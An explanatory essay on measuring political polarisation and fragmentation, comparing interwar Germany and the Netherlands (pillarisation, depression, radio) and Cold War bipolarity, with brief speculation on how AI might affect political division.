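# AI and political fragmentation, compared with the interwar years and the Cold War

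## What political fragmentation and polarisation mean and how they are measured

Political polarisation means that groups within a population are far apart in their political views or in their feelings about each other. Political fragmentation means that a population is divided into many camps, or that an audience is divided into groups that use different sources. Social scientists have long studied how electoral rules, economic crises and the media affect both. A newer question is whether the spread of artificial intelligence, by changing how people get information and by disrupting work, could split public opinion into camps that share few facts and cannot follow one another's reasoning.

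Two earlier periods offer models for such a split, and they look quite different. Between the world wars many ideologies competed at once, as in Weimar Germany with its crowded parliament. In the Cold War two blocs of states faced each other for four decades. To ask whether AI will "polarise" politics is to leave open which of these one has in mind. The word also covers at least five things that can change separately:

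- Distance on policy, or ideological polarisation: how far apart people or parties stand on matters such as taxes or immigration.
- Hostility, or affective polarisation: how much supporters of one party dislike supporters of another.
- The number of camps.
- Overlap: the share of two groups' answers or sources that coincide, where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means nothing in common.
- Understanding of opponents. Where it fails altogether the result is mutual incomprehension, a state in which camps cannot describe one another's views accurately or agree on what would count as evidence.

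*Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) divides the term more finely, into nine senses, including the distance between the most extreme people, the emptiness of the middle ground, the unity of each group and the equality of the groups in size. Bramson and colleagues point out that, for any two of these senses, one can construct a case in which one rises while the other stays the same or falls. A claim that polarisation has risen is therefore nearly meaningless until someone specifies which sense they mean.

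This problem is practical as well as logical. In *Mass Polarization*, Lelkes (2016) applied several definitions to the American public, using national election surveys from 1972 to 2012. The public as a whole had not moved towards the extremes, but declared Democrats and Republicans had less in common than before and felt much colder towards each other's parties. These results give some support to both sides of the long-running debate over whether Americans are polarised.

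### Counting camps

Researchers usually count parties using the effective number of parties, a measure Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera devised in the late 1970s. It equals one divided by the sum of the parties' squared vote shares (1/Σp²). Squaring shrinks small shares proportionally much more than large ones, so a party with 1 per cent of the vote barely changes the result.

In an invented country, four parties win 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the vote. The squares of these shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30, and 1/0.30 is 3.33. The country is therefore about as fragmented as one with three and a third equal parties. The same calculation works with shares of seats, and the difference between the two results shows how much the electoral system has reduced fragmentation.

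Trinity College Dublin's *Effective number of parties* warns that very different party systems can produce the same value. Three equal parties give 3.00, but so does a system in which one party takes half the vote and three others take a sixth each (the squared shares, 0.25 plus three times 0.028, sum to 0.333, and 1 divided by that is 3). If seats match votes, any two parties can form a majority in the first system, while every majority in the second needs the largest party.

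It is also not obvious whether a higher number means more polarisation or less. Bramson and colleagues suggest this same formula, which ecologists call the inverse Simpson index, for two of their nine senses of polarisation. A high value indicates diverse opinion, and hence low polarisation, in one sense, but evenly matched rivals, and hence high polarisation, in the other.

### Measuring what two groups share

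Overlap measures how similarly two groups answer a question. It equals 1 − ½Σ|a − b|, where a and b are the shares of the first and second groups that give a particular answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers.

Suppose a survey asks supporters of two parties why prices rose. Among supporters of party A, 60 per cent blame wages, 30 per cent energy costs and 10 per cent company profits. Among supporters of party B, the figures are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. As proportions, the differences are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.8. Half of that is 0.4, and subtracting it from 1 gives an overlap of 0.6.

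A more intuitive way to get the same number is to add up the smaller of the two shares for each answer, which is the part the groups have in common: 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.6. *Overlap and dissimilarity*, a sociologist's blog post, derives one version from the other with the identity min(a, b) = ½(a + b − |a − b|). It also shows that one minus the overlap equals the dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation between neighbourhoods. In the example, 40 per cent of one party's supporters would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match. The arithmetic is the same if the answers are news sources instead of opinions. The overlap does not measure how far apart the answers are, so two groups that disagree mildly can have the same overlap as two that disagree strongly.

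The overlap between parties can fall sharply without anyone changing their views. In a hypothetical electorate of 100, half the voters want higher taxes and half want lower taxes. Party A starts with 30 voters who want higher taxes and 20 who want lower, and party B has the reverse, so the overlap is 0.8. If 30 voters then switch to the party that better matches their view, A has 45 who want higher taxes and 5 who want lower, B has the reverse, and the overlap falls to 0.2. Political scientists call this growing match between people's party and their other views and identities partisan sorting. It can happen without anyone becoming more extreme.

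Political scientists have disagreed about whether sorting counts as polarisation. Morris Fiorina granted that America's parties had moved apart but thought this unimportant, because most of the movement came from sorting. Mehlhaff (2025) disagrees in *Mass Polarization across Time and Space*, and defines polarisation as the combination of distance between groups and agreement within them. Mehlhaff's definition seems more useful for the narrower issue of whether camps share any facts, because a voter in the unsorted party A meets plenty of disagreement among fellow supporters, while a voter in the sorted one meets hardly any.

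### When the measures disagree

In two more invented countries, a survey asks people to pick the main cause of the nation's troubles from a list of six. The first country has two parties of equal size. In each, 85 per cent of supporters pick their party's favourite cause and 3 per cent pick each of the other five. The effective number of parties is 2, and the overlap is 0.03 on each of the six answers, or 0.18 in total.

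The second country has six equal parties, each with its own favourite cause. Of each party's supporters, 40 per cent choose that party's cause and 12 per cent choose each of the other five. The effective number of parties is 6, and the overlap between any two is 0.72. Party leaders have something to bargain over because many of their voters already agree with other parties. If the second country turned into the first, its party system would become a third as fragmented, but its parties would lose most of their common ground.

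Political fragmentation and polarisation are only loosely connected. In 1993 New Zealand adopted proportional representation, which makes room for more parties, and its measured ideological polarisation then doubled, according to *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025). Yet in Mehlhaff's comparison across countries, proportional systems are on average less ideologically polarised than majoritarian ones.

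Parties also often divide most sharply over a different issue from the one that most divides their citizens, according to *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), which covers attitudes in 155 countries. Some of those public divisions will be over cross-cutting issues, which split people along a different line from the main party division. An effective number of parties computed from votes would not capture these divisions at all.

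### Warmth ratings

Hostility must be measured separately, most commonly with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate a party from 0 to 100. In the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, respondents are told that ratings above 50 mean warm and favourable feelings, ratings below 50 mean the opposite, and 50 means neither. A respondent's affective polarisation is their rating of their own party minus their rating of the other one.

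In face-to-face and telephone interviews, Americans' average rating of the opposite party fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024, according to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025). The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* shows that ratings of people's own party hardly changed, from 70.7 in 1978 to 70.1 in 2024, but it reports a steeper fall for the other party, from 48.0 to 20.6. The discrepancy is probably due to the recent addition of self-completed forms, on which people rate the other party some 6 to 8 points lower than they do in interviews. The 22-point drop in interviews alone is still very large.

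Good Authority cautions that a low rating is not evidence of hatred, since the question covers only warmth and favour. It adds that respondents who rate "the Democratic Party" may be thinking of its leaders and activists rather than ordinary Democrats. Researchers therefore also ask about opponents' character or respondents' willingness to mix with them. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) notes that this variety of questions makes studies hard to compare.

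With more than two parties, the subtraction is harder because researchers must decide how to combine feelings about several rivals. *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies* puts every rating on a 0–10 scale to help compare countries, but a common scale does not settle how to combine the ratings. Mehlhaff compared five existing datasets of affective polarisation and found that in half of the ten pairings the correlation was below 0.5, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Two datasets that apply the same index to different collections of election surveys correlated at only 0.38. At present, trends within one long-running survey deserve much more trust than international rankings of hostility, which deserve little.

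Dislike and disagreement don't always occur together. In Spain, after the rise of the new parties Vox and Podemos, Mehlhaff's estimates show high hostility but low distance on policy. The difference may matter for democracy. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* cites surveys from 53 countries in which high hostility is associated with democratic backsliding, while high policy distance is not. This is a correlation, and the backsliding could just as well cause the hostility.

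### What people think their opponents think

A perception gap is the difference between what people think the other side believes and what it does believe. *The Perception Gap* (Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon, 2019) surveyed 2,100 American adults in the week after the 2018 midterm elections. Republicans said whether they agreed with seven statements, such as "Racism still exists in America", and Democrats guessed what percentage of Republicans had agreed. Republicans did the same for seven statements put to Democrats. 79 per cent of Republicans agreed with the statement on racism, while Democrats guessed 51 per cent on average, a gap of 28 points. Each person's score was the average of their gaps on the seven statements. Overall, both sides believed that 55 per cent of their opponents held extreme views, when about 30 per cent did.

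People who had no idea what the other side thought, and answered "about half" every time, would produce much the same gaps. Democrats' average guesses about Republicans all fell between 41 and 52 per cent, while the true figures ranged from 46 to 85. The gap nearly vanished where Republicans were evenly split (on whether Donald Trump is a flawed person, 47 guessed against 48 actual) and was widest where almost all of them agreed. Yudkin and colleagues argue against this reading by noting that the least politically engaged Americans had the smallest gaps, but answering "about half" would put those people closer to the truth than a confident wrong answer would.

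Committed partisans' guesses are better evidence of real misperception. Those the study calls progressive activists guessed between 26 and 40 per cent on the same seven statements, well below the 50 per cent that someone unsure might guess. Later surveys have found similar guesses among ordinary party supporters. More in Common's *What We Get Wrong About Each Other* describes a 2022 survey in which 93 per cent of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from their past, while Democrats guessed that 35 per cent would.

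The choice of statements affects all such results, as More in Common, the organisation behind the 2019 study, acknowledges. Writing in *The Atlantic* about research on online samples, Victoria Parker reported large gaps only on a particular kind of issue, and said people guessed more accurately on many standard policy questions. A gap in one year also does not show that the gap is growing. Lelkes found that Americans had come to see the parties as further apart, but that the parties' supporters had in fact moved further apart too, so Americans' beliefs had, if anything, become more accurate. These surveys also test only whether people can describe their opponents' views, and not whether the two sides would accept the same evidence, which is the other half of mutual incomprehension.

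### Division within countries and between them

"Cold War polarisation" can mean either that the international system was bipolar (dominated by two rival powers and their allies) or that the citizens of a single country were divided. A bipolar international system is compatible with either consensus or bitter division within a country.

The overlap formula distinguishes division within countries from division between them. If everyone in one country gives one answer and everyone in another country gives a different one, the overlap between parties inside either country is 1 and the overlap between the two countries is 0. Mehlhaff's dataset, which spans 92 countries and 49 years, measures only division within countries, as do warmth ratings and perception gaps, so none of them can confirm or refute a claim about blocs. Rival national AI systems could conceivably draw each country's citizens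 together while setting the countries further apart.

### Three outcomes and two routes

The evidence on AI can be compared with three possible outcomes within a country. The public could split into many camps, each with its own sources and account of events. It could harden into two hostile camps, or it could converge on one set of views. The table applies the formulas to the invented six-answer question and includes the six bargaining parties for comparison. Its middle column applies 1/Σp² to the whole public's answers instead of its votes.

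| Invented case | Effective number of parties | Effective number of answers | Overlap between two parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six separate camps | 6 | 6.0 | 0.18 |
| Two hostile camps | 2 | 2.6 | 0.18 |
| Convergence, with two parties | 2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Six parties that bargain | 6 | 6.0 | 0.72 |

Both measures are needed, because overlap alone does not show whether there are two separate camps or six, and a count of parties does not distinguish two hostile camps from convergence. High overlap can also occur without convergence. On a perfectly cross-cutting issue, which splits each party down the middle, overlap is 1 even though half the country disagrees with the other half. The table does not measure hostility, which would require something like a warmth rating. The Spanish case suggests that people can agree on a good deal and still dislike each other. Convergence is not always good,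 since a whole public can converge on a mistake.

A technology could lead to any of these outcomes by two routes. The information route works by changing what people read and hear. A medium that offers every group its own channel favours many camps, one that caters to two partisan audiences favours two camps, and one that gives everybody the same answers favours convergence. AI chatbots could in principle do any of the three, depending on how much their answers vary from user to user.

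AI could also affect polarisation through jobs and incomes. *AI politics polarization and chaos*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that AI will create a new political divide, with owners of capital and manual workers among the winners and educated office workers among the losers. This divide would cut across current party lines in many countries, so it might weaken existing camps before new ones formed. But economic hardship may not polarise people in any regular way. In Mehlhaff's data, the worldwide correlation between unemployment and polarisation the following year is below 0.04, whether polarisation is measured by policy distance or by hostility. Higher unemployment goes with more hostility between parties in liberal democracies but markedly less in closed autocracies, perhaps because citizens there unite against the government.

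## 1918–1939: many ideologies, economic crisis and radio

German voters in May 1928 chose among Social Democrats, Communists, Catholics, nationalist conservatives, two liberal parties, National Socialists, a small-business party and several parties for farmers. The Social Democrats came first with just under 30 per cent. The parties disagreed about the system of government as well as policy. The Communists wanted a workers' revolution, many conservatives wanted the monarchy back, and the Nazis wanted to abolish parliamentary democracy. Much of Europe had a similar range of choices between the wars, and communists and fascists could point to the Soviet Union and Fascist Italy as working examples.

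The interwar years are the nearest historical case to a public split into many separate camps. Such division did not always destroy democracy. German democracy lasted fourteen years, but the Netherlands, which was at least as divided, remained a democracy until Germany invaded in 1940.

### Lives inside the camp

The German sociologist M. Rainer Lepsius (2016), in *Système de partis et structure sociale*, a translated essay from the mid-1960s, traced Germany's parties to four "social-moral milieus", groups of people who shared a religion, regional tradition, economic position and cultural outlook. Rural Protestants, above all in eastern Prussia, followed their landlords and voted conservative. Protestant townspeople followed local judges, lawyers, teachers and newspaper editors and voted liberal. Catholics voted for the Centre Party and industrial workers for the Social Democrats. The parties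 acted as political committees for these groups, and voters were loyal first to their milieu.

Catholics were the most thoroughly organised. After 1848 the clergy, which had lost its legal privileges, began mobilising ordinary believers through parish associations, charities and social clubs, and by 1890 Catholics also had national mass organisations. The Centre Party hardly needed its own members, because these bodies brought out its voters. About 80 per cent of eligible Catholics supported it in the 1870s, and 55 per cent still did under the Weimar Republic, when women could vote too. Socialist workers built a similar network of associations, with its own moral code outside the churches. Lepsius cites an estimate that it included half the working class.

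State hostility strengthened both groups. Bismarck's government fought the Catholic Church in the Kulturkampf of the 1870s and then suppressed socialist organisations until 1890. Protestants suspected Catholics of putting Rome before Germany, especially after the pope declared himself infallible in 1870, and they suspected socialists of putting the international movement first. Lepsius considers both suspicions baseless, since neither group doubted that it was German. Germans were thus already close to mutual incomprehension half a century before radio.

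The Dutch organised their divisions even more completely and called the result *verzuiling*, or pillarisation. Catholics and orthodox Protestants built the first pillars, and Socialists and Liberals later came to count as pillars too. Ellemers writes in *Pillarization as a process of modernization* that the main pillars had their own political parties, trade unions, schools, broadcasting corporations, welfare agencies and sports associations. There was a Catholic university and a Calvinist one. A Catholic could go from nursery school to university among Catholics, read a Catholic newspaper, listen to Catholic radio and buy Catholic insurance. Journalists explained each day's events according to their pillar's worldview, and the people who ran a party often ran its main newspaper as well. Any two pillars must have shared almost no sources of news.

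Attempts to set up a single national broadcaster failed in the late 1920s, and in 1930 the Dutch government divided airtime among associations according to their philosophy of life. This halved the airtime of AVRO, a general broadcaster that wanted programmes to offend no one and unite the nation. On 6 September 1930 about 140,000 people protested against the change in The Hague, the largest demonstration the country had seen. The protest failed, and listeners adapted. Between 1930 and 1939 the Catholic broadcaster's membership doubled from 80,000 to 161,000 and the orthodox Protestant broadcaster's grew from 70,000 to 126,000, while AVRO's rose only from 180,000 to 197,000.

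Historians have questioned both accounts. Kennedy and Zwemer, in *Religion in the Modern Netherlands and the Problems of Pluralism*, question how useful the concept of pillarisation is. The AVRO episode suggests one reason for doubt, since the Liberal "pillar" consisted partly of people who had never asked to belong to one. For Germany, Winkler (1992), in *Sozialstruktur und Parteiensystem in Deutschland*, tested Lepsius's claim that the party system developed steadily from 1871 to 1928. He found that between 1912 and 1924 some links between social groups and parties held, but others changed gradually or abruptly. The milieus existed, but they were probably less sharply separated than the four-part scheme implies.

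### Why the Dutch camps could govern together

The standard theory in political science at the time was that divisions do little harm when they cut across one another but become dangerous when they coincide, so that the same people are opponents in religion, class and politics. By this theory, the Netherlands should have been in serious trouble. In *The consociational democracy theme*, the Dutch scholar Hans Daalder (2011) recalls a leading American colleague saying, "You know, your country theoretically cannot exist."

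The best-known answer comes from Lijphart's *The Politics of Accommodation* (1967), which covers the half-century from 1917. Ordinary members of the pillars kept apart, while their leaders worked together. According to Lijphart, disputes over religion and class threatened the whole system by about 1910, and the leaders saw this. In 1917 they settled these disputes in a single deal that met the religious parties' demands on church schools and brought in universal suffrage and proportional representation. Lijphart argues that separation even helped, because leaders could make concessions without losing followers who were loyal and had little contact with the other side.

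Daalder reverses the causal order, arguing that compromise among elites came before the pillars. City councils and provinces in the old Dutch Republic had no strong central executive above them, so Dutch elites had been bargaining with one another since the sixteenth century. In 1910 neither Catholics nor Socialists had a well-organised mass following, and the pillars' dense networks grew up mostly after 1917. On this reading, the leaders' habit of compromise kept the country from ever coming close to breakdown, and the 1917 deal gave each group the security to build its own institutions. Daalder also quotes the political scientist Eric Nordlinger's complaint that Lijphart's evidence comes almost entirely from the years after 1945, although the severe conflicts had ended decades earlier. That objection is hard to answer, and Daalder's chronology seems more convincing than Lijphart's.

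Both versions emphasise cooperation among leaders, and Germany differed in this respect. The Dutch state included its religious minorities and workers by paying for their schools and giving them parliamentary seats in proportion to their votes. The German Empire had prosecuted Catholics and Social Democrats, and by the time the Weimar Republic offered them a full share in government, conservatives had questioned their loyalty for two generations.

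The balance between camps also matters. Daalder's review distinguishes countries where one group might win a majority alone, or where two groups are evenly matched, from countries with several groups, none of which can hope to dominate. Austria had two large camps, as self-contained as the Dutch pillars, and they fought a civil war in 1934. In the Netherlands, every pillar was a minority and had to find partners.

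The camps themselves also differed. Orthodox Dutch Protestants had a pillar, whereas the Protestant middle class in Germany had only a loose milieu that depended on the prestige of local notables and was breaking up well before the Depression. In Lepsius's table, the liberal parties' share of the vote fell from 23 per cent in 1919 to 14 per cent in 1928, while the share of parties outside the four traditional groupings, including the Nazis, rose from 2 to 17 per cent. Catholics and socialists, who lived the most separate lives, resisted the Nazis best, and the voters who became available to a new movement were mainly those whose camp was dissolving.

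Lepsius did not conclude that closed milieus are good for democracy. Parties that exist to protect a milieu have little to offer people outside it, and none of the four could win over the voters the liberals were losing. The protection could also fail suddenly, as it did in 1933, when the clergy withdrew its support from the Centre Party and the party collapsed almost at once.

Germany and the Netherlands differed in many other ways. Germany had lost a world war and owed reparations, and its currency had collapsed in 1923. The Netherlands had been neutral. We can't tell from these two countries alone how much of the contrast was due to the conduct of leaders.

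### What a count of German parties misses

In Germany, the effective number of parties (one divided by the sum of squared vote shares) fell from 6.7 in May 1928 to 4.4 in July 1932. These figures are calculated from the official table *Die Wahlen zum Deutschen Reichstag von 1919 bis 1933*. The squared shares add up to 0.149 for 1928, of which the Social Democrats account for 0.089. For 1932 they add up to 0.226, of which the Nazis account for 0.139. The calculation omits the squared shares of the smallest parties, which the table groups as "others". Counting them as a single party would lower the 1928 figure only to 6.6.

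| Election | Effective number of parties | Nazi and Communist votes combined | Nazi and Communist seats combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1928 | 6.7 | 13.3% | 66 of 491 |
| September 1930 | 7.3 | 31.5% | 184 of 577 |
| July 1932 | 4.4 | 51.6% | 319 of 608 |
| November 1932 | 4.9 | 49.9% | 296 of 584 |
| March 1933 | 3.8 | 56.2% | 369 of 647 |

The effective number of parties in the first column rose slightly in 1930, then fell by July 1932 to about the level of a normal multi-party democracy. That count does not show that the two parties that rejected the republic now held a majority of seats between them. They would never form a government together, and no one else could form a majority without one of them. Parliament could still block a government, but chancellors had been ruling by presidential decree since 1930. During the July 1932 campaign, the Nazi SA, the Communist Red Front and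 the pro-republican Reichsbanner fought in the streets and meeting halls of several cities, according to German History in Documents and Images' *National Socialist German Workers' Party (NSDAP) Election Poster (1932)*.

The formula fails here because it counts a vote for a party that will bargain the same as a vote for one that wants to close the parliament down.

Grouping the same votes by milieu is more informative. Between May 1928 and July 1932, the two Catholic parties rose from 15 to 16 per cent, while the Social Democrats and Communists together fell from 40 to 36. The Nazis rose from 3 per cent to 37, and all the remaining parties (conservatives, liberals, farmers, small business and others) fell from 42 to 11. This fits Lepsius's account closely, but national totals do not show how voters moved between parties. The number of valid votes also rose by six million, so many Nazi voters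 may have been people who had stayed at home in 1928.

Lepsius's categories also obscure a change inside the labour camp, because they count Social Democrats and Communists together. Communists made up about a quarter of that camp's vote in 1928 and two-fifths in July 1932. The camp held on to its voters, but a growing share of them had given up on the republic.

### Depression, financial crisis and austerity

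The Depression is the obvious explanation for these numbers, but Germany may not have been typical. De Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke (2013), in *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s*, compared the vote for right-wing extremists with economic growth across countries and elections between the wars. They found that hard times raised that vote, but that growth or contraction over several years mattered more than the growth rate at the time of the election. Slumps that governments allowed to continue therefore did much more damage than a single bad year.

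The effect also depended heavily on the country. It was largest in countries with a short history of democracy, in those whose electoral systems let small parties into parliament easily, and in those that had lost the First World War. Germany had all three features, while the United States had none and remained a democracy through one of the world's deepest depressions. This variation may explain why Mehlhaff, whose data cover recent decades, found almost no worldwide correlation between unemployment and polarisation in the following year. Averaging stable and fragile democracies together can hide a large effect in the fragile ones, and a one-year lag would miss the effect of hardship that builds up slowly.

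The effects of the three conditions are difficult to separate because new democracies and defeated powers were often the same countries, and much of the evidence comes from a few cases, including Germany. Easy entry to parliament was not enough by itself, since the Netherlands had also adopted proportional representation. A study of right-wing votes also leaves out the Communists, who were part of the deadlock in Berlin.

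In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) studied whether the type of economic crisis matters, using a much longer period, from 1870 to 2014. It seems to matter a lot. The economist Brad DeLong (2015), in *Must-Read*, picked out their central result, that far-right parties gain most from financial crises and parliaments become more fractionalised (divided among more parties), but that neither happens after normal recessions or severe non-financial shocks. This result is an average over many crises, so it describes the usual aftermath and is a poor guide to the worst cases. Germany's effective number of parties rose from 6.7 to 7.3 in 1930, which fits the pattern of fractionalisation, but the pattern no longer held in 1932 because one extreme party had by then absorbed most of the small ones.

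It is less clear why banking crises are different. Voters may blame bankers and politicians for a financial crash but not for a bad harvest or an oil shock. Or financial crises may last longer, in which case the finding is another version of the point about cumulative decline. Job losses from AI automation would be a severe shock but not a financial one, unless they came with a crash, so on this evidence they would not necessarily produce the interwar pattern.

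Comparisons within Germany avoid some of these difficulties because every district had the same constitution and parties and had been through the same war. *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) uses votes from a thousand districts and a hundred cities in the four elections from 1930 to 1933. Areas with harsher austerity (spending cuts and tax rises) gave the Nazis a higher share of the vote. These areas also had higher death rates, and places with higher death rates were more likely to vote Nazi, which suggests that austerity increased the Nazi vote through the hardship it caused.

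The places with the deepest cuts may have been those whose economies, and therefore tax revenues, had already collapsed, in which case the slump caused both the austerity and the Nazi vote. Galofré-Vilà and colleagues tried to deal with this by using an instrumental variable, a source of differences in austerity that should have no effect of its own on voting. They also compared pairs of districts on either side of a border where policy changed abruptly but local conditions presumably did not. The result held with both methods. But comparing harder-hit and less-hit districts is little help in estimating how many votes the Nazis would have won nationally under a more generous budget, since every district lived under the same national government and heard the same debate about it. In *Fiscal austerity and the rise of the Nazis* (2020), the same researchers accept that unemployment, the Depression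 and the Treaty of Versailles indisputably played a part as well.

The long slump therefore explains when voters turned against the parties in charge better than it explains which parties they chose instead. It did not determine whether they went to the Nazis, to the Communists or, as American voters did in 1932, to the mainstream opposition.

### Radio under three kinds of control

Radio arrived in the same years, and countries organised it differently. The Dutch divided it among the camps, and American stations were mostly private. In Germany, the state postal company and private investors set up nine regional broadcasters in 1923 and 1924. At first these offered concerts, plays, lectures, sport and weather, with almost no politics.

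Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, later claimed that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues could test this in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015) because German programmes changed sharply twice. In 1929 nationalists campaigned for a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, and the government responded by adding political news slanted in its favour. Other parties got airtime, but the Nazis and Communists did not. At the end of January 1933, Hitler became chancellor and took over the stations, which were broadcasting Nazi propaganda within days.

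Adena and colleagues estimated the strength of the radio signal in each locality from the terrain and the location and power of the transmitters. They also used data on radio subscriptions, which exist for 1931 to 1933, and tested whether Nazi support grew faster or slower where people could receive the broadcasts. To remove the effect of fixed differences between places, such as whether a town was Catholic or Protestant, they compared each locality with its own earlier results.

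Radio worked against the Nazis as long as the republic controlled it. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3 per cent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2. Government broadcasts also reduced support for the 1929 referendum and raised President Hindenburg's vote against Hitler in 1932. After five weeks of Nazi control, the effect had reversed. Without radio, the party would have won 41.0 per cent in March 1933 instead of 43.9, a difference of about a quarter of its gain since November. Radio had no effect on Nazi party membership before 1933 but increased it afterwards.

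Radio propaganda persuaded some listeners more than others. Later in the 1930s, Nazi broadcasts increased both denunciations of Jews and antisemitic letters to the newspaper *Der Stürmer*, but chiefly in places with a long history of antisemitism. Adena and colleagues identified these places partly from pogroms during the Black Death of 1348–1350. The broadcasts had the opposite effect in places that had had a sizeable Jewish community but no such history. If propaganda had only signalled that persecution would go unpunished, it should not have backfired anywhere, so some listeners must have judged the message itself and rejected it.

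Some historians think radio made little difference. Adena and colleagues quote Clemens Zimmermann's view that Goebbels's boasts misled later scholars into exaggerating the power of his propaganda. The paper's own estimates partly support this view, because a change of three or four percentage points is modest and many of the poor workers whom the Nazis were courting in early 1933 had no radio. The estimate for the March 1933 election may also be distorted by intimidation. By then the police had arrested Communist leaders, emergency decrees had suspended most civil liberties and terror was spreading. If intimidation happened to be worse near the transmitters, where reception was better, some of its effect would be counted as an effect of radio. The 1930 estimate does not have this weakness and deserves more confidence.

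In the United States, Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, had 30 million radio listeners a week. He mixed populist economics with antisemitism and sympathy for fascism, and by 1936 he was attacking President Franklin Roosevelt. Wang (2021), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, found that Roosevelt did worse that year in places more exposed to the programme. The effect was larger among Catholics and persisted after Coughlin had left the air. As in the German study, hills and valleys altered signal strength for reasons unrelated to politics. A summary in sciencenews.dk's *Tianyi Wang* puts Roosevelt's loss at about two percentage points for each standard deviation of additional exposure, roughly the gap between a place with average reception and one well above average.

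Wang estimated in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that Coughlin turned about 28 per cent of his listeners against Roosevelt. Studies of news media usually find between 6 and 20 per cent, and one put Fox News at about 11, so Wang's figure is high enough to warrant some suspicion. Terrain determines who can hear a programme but not who chooses to listen, so the calculation depends on an estimate of the audience in each place. Anything else that varied with reception would also distort it. Wang's online appendix to *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* adds a test using places where exposure changed abruptly over a short distance. The two-point effect on the vote is the safer estimate, and it was far too small to change the result, since Roosevelt won by a landslide.

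The three systems carried different risks. Germany's single national system let the Weimar government keep extremists off the air, but it also gave Hitler control of a complete propaganda network on his first day in office. Under the Dutch system, a party that won an election did not acquire its rivals' stations, but hardly any listener heard an opposing view by accident. American stations gave a talented demagogue an enormous audience without any government decision to do so. How much the form of control mattered in each country is a matter of judgement, since only the German study covers the same network under two governments.

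### What crisis and broadcasting explain together

Radio somewhat slowed the Nazis' rise, and the sizes of these effects rule out its having brought them to prominence. Their vote share rose from 2.6 per cent in 1928 to 37.3 per cent in July 1932, while the stations were closed to them and the news was hostile. The Depression is a far better explanation for the timing of the rise, and the dissolution of the Protestant milieus is a far better explanation for which voters moved. The rise required both. The liberal parties had been losing voters for years before 1929, but most of those voters had gone to small interest parties rather than to Hitler. Catholics and socialists went through the same slump and mostly stayed with their parties or moved to the Communists.

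Radio came closer to deciding the outcome in March 1933, when the Nazis and their conservative allies won a narrow majority of 51.9 per cent between them. Without the 2.9 percentage points that Adena and colleagues attribute to radio, they would have had 49.0 per cent, assuming that none of those votes would have gone to the conservatives instead. But by then the government's power no longer depended only on votes. On 31 March it cancelled the Communists' 81 seats by law, which would have given the coalition a majority in any case. A week earlier, the Enabling Act, passed with the Centre Party's votes, had given it the power to rule by decree.

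Hitler became chancellor through a decision by a few political leaders, which neither economic distress nor propaganda explains. The Nazis had lost two million votes between July and November 1932, and President Hindenburg had already refused once to appoint him. Hindenburg agreed in January 1933 after negotiations with the former chancellor Franz von Papen, who believed the arrangement would keep the Nazis under control. Like the Dutch leaders who had made a deal to protect every camp, German leaders could act independently of their followers, but they used that freedom to bring into government a party that meant to abolish the others.

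## 1947–1989: two blocs abroad, consensus or division at home

In March 1947 President Harry Truman asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, and said that nearly every nation now had to choose between two ways of life. In June the United States offered Europe the aid that became the Marshall Plan, and the Soviet Union made its East European allies refuse it. Each side then formed a military alliance, NATO in 1949 and the Warsaw Pact in 1955.

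The contest became a stalemate because neither side could gain by attacking the other. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and by the late 1960s both superpowers had a second-strike capability, meaning they could absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker. Each also tolerated what the other did inside its own bloc. NATO did not intervene when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 or occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968, and the line between the blocs in Europe hardly moved in forty years. Elsewhere the two sides fought through allies and clients, and millions died in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan. The "long peace" of these years was therefore mainly a peace among the strongest states.

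### Whether two powers are safer than many

Political scientists disagreed about whether such a system was stable or just lucky. In *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964), Kenneth Waltz argued that two superpowers are safer than several great powers. Superpowers do not need their allies to survive, so an ally cannot drag them into a war. In 1914 Germany had few allies, so it gave Austria-Hungary a free hand against Serbia. In 1956 the United States could force Britain and France out of the Suez Canal zone because it did not depend on them. Waltz added that each superpower knows which rival to watch, whereas a government with several rivals is more likely to misjudge one of them.

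Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, expected war to become rarer and less intense as the number of powers grew. Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. Two powers are on opposite sides of every quarrel, but when there are five, opponents on one matter may later be partners on another. A power with four rivals can also give each of them only a quarter of its attention on average. If an arms race needs a minimum of attention to keep going, more powers should mean fewer arms races. Waltz agreed that attention would be divided but thought this made mistakes likely.

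Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "bipolarity". Twenty years later, Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, distinguished two things that both sides had called by that name. One is the concentration of power in two states, and the other is the clustering of states into two hostile groups with hardly any in between. Europe in the early 1950s had both. By the early 1970s, power was still concentrated but the clusters had loosened. In the Second World War, there had been two clusters but more than two great powers. Waltz's argument is about the concentration of power, while Deutsch and Singer's is mostly about clusters, so both could be right.

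Wayman tested this on wars among the great powers between 1815 and 1965, measuring the system about every five years. The two kinds of bipolarity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 on one measure and 0.12 on another. Three-quarters of the wars that broke out were small when the two strongest states held more than half of all great-power capabilities, and three-quarters were large when they held less, which favours Waltz. In the twentieth century, alliances tended to loosen before periods with less war, which favours Deutsch and Singer, but in the nineteenth century they loosened before periods with more.

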